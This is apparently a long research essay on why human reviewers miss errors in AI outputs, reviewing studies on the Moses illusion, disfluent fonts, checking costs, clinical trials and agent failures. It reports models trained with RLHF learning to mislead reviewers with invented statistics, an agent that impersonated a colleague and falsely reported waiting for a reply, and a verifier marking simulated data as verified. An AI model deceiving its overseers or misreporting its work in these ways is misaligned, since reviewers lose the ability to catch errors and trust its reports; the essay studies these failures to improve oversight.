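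Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They offered "can't say" as an option every time. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which had a false premise. The students knew that some questions might be faulty, but they still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the faulty ones. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions, which would be their catch rate as reviewers, and for 11% of the sound questions, which would be their false alarm rate. Ignorance probably explains some of the misses, since a separate group of students could supply the missing fact only about 70% of the time. Paying for correct answers in two later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

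The leading explanation is that people check whether a question roughly fits what they know, rather than comparing every word with what they remember. Moses fits because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead, the illusion disappeared. Many errors in records are plausible in the way Moses is. Any pharmacist would question a recorded weight of 700 kg for a child, but confusing pounds with kilograms changes a weight by a factor of only 2.2, which often leaves it within the range of real patients.

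Grammar may also help to hide a false premise. *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* points out that the Moses question presupposes that Moses took the animals and asks only how many. Readers pay less attention to what a sentence presupposes than to what it states. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved Moses to the start of a plain statement and asked whether it was true or false, and the error rate fell to 26.5%. Because they changed both the task and the word order, either could explain the drop. Still, AI outputs presuppose a great deal. A recommendation that begins "for a child of 70 kg" presupposes the child's weight and states only the dose.

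Psychologists call the Moses question an illusion because people who fall for it already know the right answer. The experiments therefore apply best to premise errors that reviewers could catch from memory, such as a legal brief that credits a famous ruling to the wrong court. Earlier work that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite found that expertise reduces the illusion, but a pharmacist can't know from expertise the weight of a child she has never met.

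### Would harder reading help?

If people miss false premises because a text is easy to read, they should notice more of them when it is harder to read. Song and Schwarz tested this with 32 undergraduates, who answered two questions in either black Arial or a grey typeface that imitates brush lettering. The instructions warned that some questions might be ill-formed. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (the Bible says it was Noah), 88% answered "two" in the easy font and 53% in the hard one. A second experiment asked 60 undergraduates what swallowed Joshua (the Bible says it was Jonah), and 47% gave the tempting answer in the easy font and 23% in the hard one.

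The hard font also made students less accurate when the obvious answer was right. In the first experiment, 88% of those given the easy font correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, compared with 53% of those given the hard one. The second experiment found a smaller drop, from 63% to 50%, which could have been chance. Song and Schwarz conclude that difficult print makes people doubt the first answer that comes to mind, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

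This makes it hard to say whether the font improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* raises the same problem with research on hard-to-read fonts and reasoning puzzles. That research counted correct answers without accounting for changes in how willing people were to accept a conclusion.

Attempts to repeat this kind of result have mostly failed. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the three puzzles of the original Cognitive Reflection Test (Shaw and Nave later used an extended version). Students who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 in a normal font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, covering 7,367 people in total. The averages were 1.42 in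 hard-to-read fonts and 1.43 in normal ones, and only the original experiment found a significant benefit. The whole effect in that experiment came from one puzzle, which unusually few students solved in the normal font.

Meyer and Frederick also tried the Moses question on 539 people waiting for Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. In the normal font, 69% answered "two", and in the hard-to-read one 66% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they did not warn people about faulty questions. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, a student project (Boskovic, 2024), kept the warning and found an effect. Of the 51 people in its main analysis, 92% answered "two" in the easy font and 69% in the hard one. The font made no clear difference to answers to the question about Switzerland.

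Across the two Moses experiments that included a warning, 90% of people answered "two" when the question was in an easy font and 63% when it was in a hard one, but the experiments had only 83 participants in total. A hard font may help only people who already know to look for a faulty question, or these small experiments may have exaggerated a weak effect. A large trial that varied both the font and the warning could show which explanation is right.

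The similar idea that hard-to-read fonts help people remember what they read has also found little support. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a review of 25 articles with 3,135 participants that found no effect on recall.

These failures cast doubt on the idea that people become more careful when reading is difficult, so an organisation shouldn't expect to improve its reviews much by making AI outputs harder to read. The failures don't contradict the finding that easily read statements seem truer.

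### What good writing used to show

Trusting good writing was once fairly sensible. Writing clearly about a subject took time and some knowledge of it, so a polished report was weak evidence that its author had been careful. Suppose that half of all reports come from careful authors, and that 80% of the careful reports and 20% of the careless ones are polished. A polished report then has an 80% chance of coming from a careful author.

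Now suppose everyone gets an AI system that can polish any text. If every report is polished, the chance that a polished report is careful falls to 50%, which is what a reader would have guessed without opening it. Polish can even become a sign of carelessness if careless authors use the AI more. If 95% of their reports are polished while careful authors stay at 80%, a polished report has only a 46% chance of being careful.

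Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a reversal of this kind in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers researchers post online, often before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used AI. They measured writing complexity with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

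Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. The comparison is observational, so it can't show that AI help caused the difference. The AI systems of early 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

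This result also supports the argument about polish less well than it first appears to. The formula gives higher scores to text that is harder to read, so the reversal concerns writing that looks learned rather than writing that is easy to read. The measures of quality also came from reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but these reviewers gave such papers lower scores on average, so the language can't have hidden the weaknesses from them very well.

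Polish is an even weaker sign of truth when the error in an AI output is in a premise. A language model can write as smoothly about a 70 kg child as about a 31.8 kg one, because the number doesn't affect the grammar, order or tone. Bad reasoning sometimes leaves traces in the text, such as a change of position halfway through an argument, but a wrong number copied from a record leaves none.

### Training on human approval

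Developers may also have accidentally made wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people judge a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the human judges miss mistakes in persuasive text, this training will reward persuasion along with accuracy.

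*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models that were small by 2024 standards. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Training for the programming task used two simple automatic tests as a stand-in for human approval.

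The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved before and after the training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

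The training barely improved the models' accuracy. Reviewers put in no less effort on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models' wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

Training changed more than the polish of the writing. The trained model also invented better evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. It also argued for one side throughout, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The invented statistics were premise errors that a reviewer could have found by searching the passage, though three minutes was not much time to do so.

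The programs fit poorly with the idea that easy reading makes people less careful. Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on simple tests of their own, which the programs passed. The difficult code made these reviewers work a little harder, but it also took away their best chance of finding the fault.

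Wen and colleagues' models are now more than two years old, and developers have changed their training methods since. A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF made a model's responses more popular and more misleading. After the training, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering became more common in a marketplace test. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, often by omitting the fact that matters, so it can leave an argument missing a premise. Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether people catch errors, so the experiment supports only part of Wen and colleagues' result.

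### Separating polish from what comes with it

Few experiments have tested polish alone, which is the main objection to blaming it. Well-written text also tends to be longer, more detailed, better organised and more confident. Readers may respond to any of these qualities, and some are good reasons to believe a text. Detailed evidence, for example, should persuade people if it is genuine. Wen and colleagues' reviewers may have accepted the invented statistics because they looked like evidence, regardless of how well the model wrote.

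Studies of ordinary AI answers also make it hard to separate the effects of style and content. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds of tasks. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But because the answers differed in both style and content, the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of either.

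In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap" based on 918 judgements by 154 people. Participants rated news fragments from GPT-4 as more human-like than fragments from six other models. But Loth and colleagues did not measure how fluent the texts were, and a text can seem human without seeming true. They call for experiments that vary a text's features while holding its content constant.

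The experiments with coloured print and difficult fonts meet that standard because every word stayed the same. They isolate the effect of how easy the print is to read. But AI writing is polished in its wording and organisation, which are much harder to change without also changing what the text claims or how confident it sounds.

*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether eloquent wording makes experts more likely to miss an error. Experts receive advice from an AI system in more or less eloquent language, while the analysis, including one planted error, stays the same. If those who read the eloquent version miss the error more often, the wording is the likely cause. The abstract lists expected contributions but gives no results, so for now the work is more useful as a design than as evidence. The planted error is a logical one, so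 even a clear result would only show how eloquence affects the detection of reasoning errors, and people might respond differently to a false premise.

Testing whether polish hides false premises would require four versions of each output: a plain and a polished version with a true premise, and the same pair with a false one. All four should be about the same length and equally confident, and reviewers should be able to consult the source. If polish led reviewers to flag fewer false premises and also to mistakenly flag fewer true ones, it might only have made them more lenient. If they flagged fewer false premises but just as many true ones, polish would have made the false premises harder to detect.

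## The view that reviewers lack the means to check the inputs

The explanations so far fault the reader's judgment, either for trusting machines too much or for mistaking good prose for good evidence. But the pharmacist may have been as careful as anyone could reasonably ask. She checked the calculation on her screen, but she couldn't see the child whose weight it used. AI outputs usually show their reasoning, while the facts they start from are in a database, a long document or another building, and a reviewer with forty more orders to approve may have no practical way to reach them. On this view, even a trusting pharmacist might have caught the wrong weight if the child had been in the room.

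### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept a wrong AI answer have often made a strategic choice about effort. They weigh what a check would cost against what it might gain, and if checking takes about as much work as doing the whole task, many skip it. Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A check pays when

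p × d × L > cost of the check

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss if the error gets through.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $5,000 and a check finds 80% of errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, each check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80. If the AI improves until only 0.5% are wrong, each check is worth $20. A check that costs $30 in pharmacist time is then no longer worth doing, though it was before the AI improved.

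More errors may get through with the better AI. With the worse one, the pharmacist checks every output and misses a fifth of the 2% that are wrong, so 0.4% of outputs go out wrong. With the better one, she stops checking, so all of its errors get through, which is 0.5% of outputs. The hospital still saves money overall, but its doses are slightly less accurate even though the AI makes a quarter as many mistakes.

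Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a more general result by letting the reviewer choose how long to look. There is a break-even error rate below which checking does not pay:

break-even rate = k ÷ (c − R)

Here k is the average time it takes to find an existing error, c is the time later lost to an uncaught error, and R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer catches. If k is 5 minutes, c is 10 hours and R is 10 minutes, the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that, a reviewer who knows the rate checks for longer the higher it is, and the error rate after her review is always 0.85%. A better AI saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough that she can stop checking. This result assumes a particular relationship between checking time and the chance of finding an error. Under other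 assumptions, the error rate after review varies.

For premise errors, the important quantity is d. The pharmacist can redo the multiplication in seconds or compare the output with the record in a minute, but neither check has any chance of exposing a wrong weight in the record. Phoning a parent would probably expose it, but might take ten minutes, which may be more time than the check seems worth on an ordinary afternoon. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a related argument about regulated firms, where the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of its errors does. Checking a number that an AI copied from a form takes much less work than producing it, but checking a judgement can take nearly as much work as making it.

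The formula also assumes things that reviewers rarely know or feel, one of which is p, the AI's error rate. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to audit 352 outputs in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Underestimating p also wastes more time than overestimating it. In the example above, a reviewer who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 34 minutes per task, including time lost later to errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7.

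The loss may also fall on someone other than the reviewer. If the pharmacist skips the ten-minute check, the child suffers the overdose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. The value of d also changes as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

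### Whether people respond to the cost

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in a maze game with 731 people. Each player had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some players also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

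On small mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, presumably because they could solve these mazes almost as easily themselves. On the largest mazes, it led them to accept fewer. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because it was hard to follow on the maze. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 players in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. Higher pay for correct answers also made people more careful.

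These results are hard to explain by a fixed habit of deference, since how often the same kind of advice misled people depended on how easy it was to check. But the players always saw the correct maze and had everything they needed to find a bad step in a route, so the game tests how much effort it takes to find reasoning errors.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply the same idea to earlier research on AI explanations. They list 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help, and mark whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and stated confidence worked just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the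 results themselves, after the results were public.

One of Fok and Weld's examples shows the argument's limits for premise errors. An AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in an encyclopedia. They consider this easy to verify if the source is trusted. An AI that highlighted "70 kg" in the child's record would give the pharmacist the same kind of proof, and she would confirm the wrong dose faster.

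People often don't open sources, even when they are easy to open. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on or hovered over the references behind chatbot answers less than 25% of the time on every platform, and the click rate for ChatGPT was about 12%. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted sources but admitted that clicking through to them felt like too much effort.

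This is consistent with the argument that checking takes too much time and effort, since a click is followed by several minutes of reading. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that argument. Participants answered six questions with a chatbot available, and most consulted sources outside the AI either for every question (82 people) or for none (63). If each person had weighed the time and effort question by question, we would expect more of them to check some answers and not others. Personal habit, or a general dislike of effort, seems to matter at least as much.

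Lijo tested the model more directly, with AI reviewers in place of people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs drafted by another, and could look up any of nine figures in the original company filings. Lijo told the reviewers to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as 10 hours. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true rate let none through, while those told 3% made about seven fewer lookups and let through a wrong figure in 22.5% of their briefs. Across all versions of this experiment, all 20 reviewers that looked at a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviewers that had not looked at such a line. These reviewers missed errors only because they decided not to look, though people rarely have such explicit time values to guide them.

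### When the reviewer reads the same record

The usual remedy for missed errors is to add a second reviewer. Suppose the hospital adds another pharmacist, who opens the child's record, reads 70 kg, redoes the calculation and signs. If 2% of recorded weights are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is still 2% after her check. She would have read "70" whether or not it was true, so her agreement is no evidence about the child's weight. Signatures from ten more people who read the same record would look reassuring but add no evidence either.

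The AI and its reviewers all rely on the same record, so an error in it misleads all of them. A second reviewer is therefore much less useful for catching premise errors than for catching reasoning errors. If two pharmacists each catch 60% of arithmetic mistakes, and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. But neither will catch a wrong patient weight in the record if they have no other information to check it against.

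A second reader can still help by noticing that the first misread the record, or by knowing that few six-year-olds weigh 70 kg. But in the second case she catches the wrong weight using knowledge from outside the weight field, as she would with a fresh weighing or other independent data.

The same weakness affects the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. If a police database attaches the wrong name to a photograph, two careful officers can each compare the face with the photograph, find a match, and confirm the wrong person.

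### Mistakes that become inputs

Checking takes even more effort when the false premise comes from an AI agent's own earlier work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that browsed the web for them. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

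The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two users noticed this, one because the system asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the others, the premise went unstated. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart when the browser showed two. The user believed the log, so the record of the agent's work was itself a corrupted input.

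The study was small, but the users did have the agent's steps and screenshots. They found these records long and repetitive. Several looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd, and an estimated ticket price usually doesn't seem odd.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces how such errors spread. It begins with an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Every later turn depended on the false belief that it had asked Alex.

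They then analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Where they could measure it, the error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept and reused the wrong information. Most of the errors began as bad decisions or fabrications, and some as misread observations, but later agents received them as facts in a plan or a shared list.

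In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had this evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Other verifying agents used the same inputs as the agents they were checking and made the same wrong decision. Even when agents replanned or retried, as they did in 34 runs, they never fully removed the wrong information, so the same problem tended to return in a new form.

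An AI, Claude, did the annotation, and nobody has yet compared a sample of it with human judgements. In 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, though, Claude placed the error within one step of where earlier human annotators had put the decisive mistake. All the runs had failed, so the analysis can't show how often agents catch an early error and recover. The runs also had no human reviewers. A person with the full log would usually have had the means to find the early mistake, but would have had to read everything the agents had ignored.

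### Programmers and the silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do when they have the means to find an error but nothing on the screen points to it. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to build six small functions with an AI coding agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct. Two had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment identifying the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

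Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Participants readily identified the visible defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate for these. The task also more or less forced participants to deal with the visible defects, because they had to pass the check before they could move on.

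The researchers also traced how far each review of a silent defect got.

| How far the review got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Produced revealing evidence and fixed the defect | 26 |
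| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its work. One task shows why these checks failed. The program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. The supplied example ran correctly, and so would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

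The programmers produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, understood that evidence in 30 of the 35 (86%) and fixed the defect in 26. In most of the failures they never produced such evidence, even though they went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. This is good evidence that people miss errors because their checks can't find them.

The 86% probably overstates how much a revealing test helps, since the people who thought of one were likely to be better programmers or to have easier defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%. The study only partly fits this view, because participants had access to everything they needed. The requirements were correct and one click away, and participants could run any test they liked, but many didn't know where to look. More time may have helped, since successful reviews took 10.8 minutes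 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, but people may also have spent longer because they had found something to fix.

Participants also did not know that they had fallen short. In 79% of the missed cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who feels sure that she has checked enough has no reason to check again, however easy that would be.

### Physicians who saw the evidence

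If reviewers miss errors because they can't get contrary evidence, they should change their minds when they see it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, and the results are the hardest to reconcile with this view.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Afterwards the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without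 the drug.

The only important change in the second experiment, which involved 118 other physicians, was that patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug. The drug therefore had no effect, and the right answer was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
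| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians saw the outcomes on the screen, one after another, without having to open a document or phone a parent, and they still believed the labels. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The labels affected which evidence the physicians gathered as well as their final judgement. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. The three or so left untreated were far too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. A false premise can in this way lead people to collect the evidence least likely to expose it. In the same experiment, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients. This correlation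 fits that explanation but can't prove it.

The evidence was readily available but incomplete, and some of the physicians' deference was arguably reasonable. Vinas and colleagues point out that the disease was unfamiliar, that they hadn't told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and that doctors normally rely on established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The outcomes in the first experiment also gave each physician only a weak reason to doubt the labels. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. If recoveries occurred at random, the recovery rates of two groups that size would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time, even if the drug worked equally well in both.

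The physicians' error in the second experiment is much harder to excuse. Among the "less sensitive" patients, the average physician treated 11 and left 19 untreated, and about 70% recovered either way. This was a fair comparison, and it doesn't support a rating of 47. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit the treatment when most patients recover. The rating of 67.6 for the other group is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so some physicians may have counted recoveries without asking how many patients would have recovered without treatment.

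The AI is responsible for only part of this error. Because no group worked without labels, the experiment can't show how effective the physicians would have thought the drug was without them. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, which was much the same in both experiments.

A defender of the view could reply that the evidence was harder to use than it looked. To see that the drug did nothing, a physician had to keep a mental count of recoveries among treated and untreated patients in two groups over 60 decisions. A running table of the results might have corrected many of the physicians, much as the blue line did for the maze players, but Vinas and colleagues didn't try one. Without such help, giving reviewers the facts was not enough. Vinas and colleagues had also found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, using wrong labels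 that they had not explicitly presented as AI-generated.

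## The view that visible reasoning helps and wrong information misleads from any source

Some researchers argue that wrong information makes people less accurate whoever supplies it, so telling reviewers to distrust AI addresses the wrong cause. If wrong labels mislead people even when they aren't attributed to AI, the problem may have little to do with AI. A related argument is that AI systems should show more of their reasoning, because reviewers can test stated reasons but can only accept or reject an answer given without them.

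### A trial with planted errors

The dispute over distrust intensified with a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which Qazi and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

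Viewing the AI's advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group did so. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. That gap probably understates the harm, because the flawed-advice group received good advice on three of its six cases. If performance on those three was unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

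Qazi and colleagues blame automation bias. In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that inaccurate information misleads people whatever its source, even when it comes from a colleague, and that blanket scepticism towards AI is the wrong response.

The trial's design is consistent with their reading. No group worked without AI, so the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and some of the gap in scores comes from the help the first group got from good recommendations. No group heard the same errors from a human consultant. The overall scores also can't show whether a false finding misled physicians more than a faulty inference did.

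Experiments in other fields that did vary the source give mixed support to the claim that wrong information misleads from any source. Most of the Greek teachers' error on harsh marks remained even when they thought a colleague had given the mark, which fits the claim. Klingbeil's cooperation game fits it poorly, because AI advice moved many players but the same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

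### The cost of distrusting everything

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* points out that doctors ask colleagues for second opinions knowing that colleagues can be wrong, and that these opinions can still improve the doctors' work. It concludes that researchers should judge a clinician and an AI by how well they perform together.

Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, their results would combine as follows.

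| Physician alone | AI | Cases | Effect of ignoring the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Loses a correct diagnosis |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Avoids a mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | None, unless the AI's error makes things worse |

A physician who ignores the AI gets 70 cases right, and one who always follows it gets 80. If she could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, she would get 94. If she instead rejects the AI's answer whenever they disagree, she gets the 14 cases in the third row right but the 24 in the second wrong. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a hard case is often hard for both, but this scepticism still loses more cases than it saves whenever the AI is the better diagnostician.

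Rodman had helped run a trial that suggests physicians already lose a good deal in this way. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it well, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

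The gap can be much wider with later models. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A physician who treats every suggestion from such a system as suspect will make mistakes she could have avoided.

The alternative to blanket scepticism is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system about as much as it deserves in the case at hand. Researchers worried about automation bias want this too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, defines the goal as "matching scrutiny to LLM recommendation accuracy". But calibrated trust has proved hard to achieve. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic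 Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (Shimizu also co-wrote the reply) tried it with physicians at a Japanese medical university on 20 cases, and it did not significantly improve their diagnoses. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Showing the AI's reasoning might help reviewers be selective about which answers they accept. If a dose calculator shows only "1,050 mg" for a six-year-old, the pharmacist has to work out which weight it used. If it also shows 70 kg × 15 mg/kg, the false premise is visible, and she might notice that 70 kg is too high for a child that age.

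The best recent evidence for this argument comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They typed their diagnoses instead of picking from a list.

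Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points and the ranked-list group by 9.7. Neither of those two groups was significantly more accurate than the radiologists without AI.

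Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better judgement, because a radiologist who can follow the reasoning can see where it fails. To test this, they counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. For the ranked list, the table uses the first diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Matched GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were right | Matched GPT-4 when both were wrong |
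|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last column supports their explanation only in part. The step-by-step group followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than the ranked-list group, but almost exactly as many as the short-answer group. Reading the reasoning therefore didn't help radiologists reject mistakes any more than reading almost no reasoning. The 30.4% figure also comes from only four patients, because GPT-4 got the other 16 right in that format.

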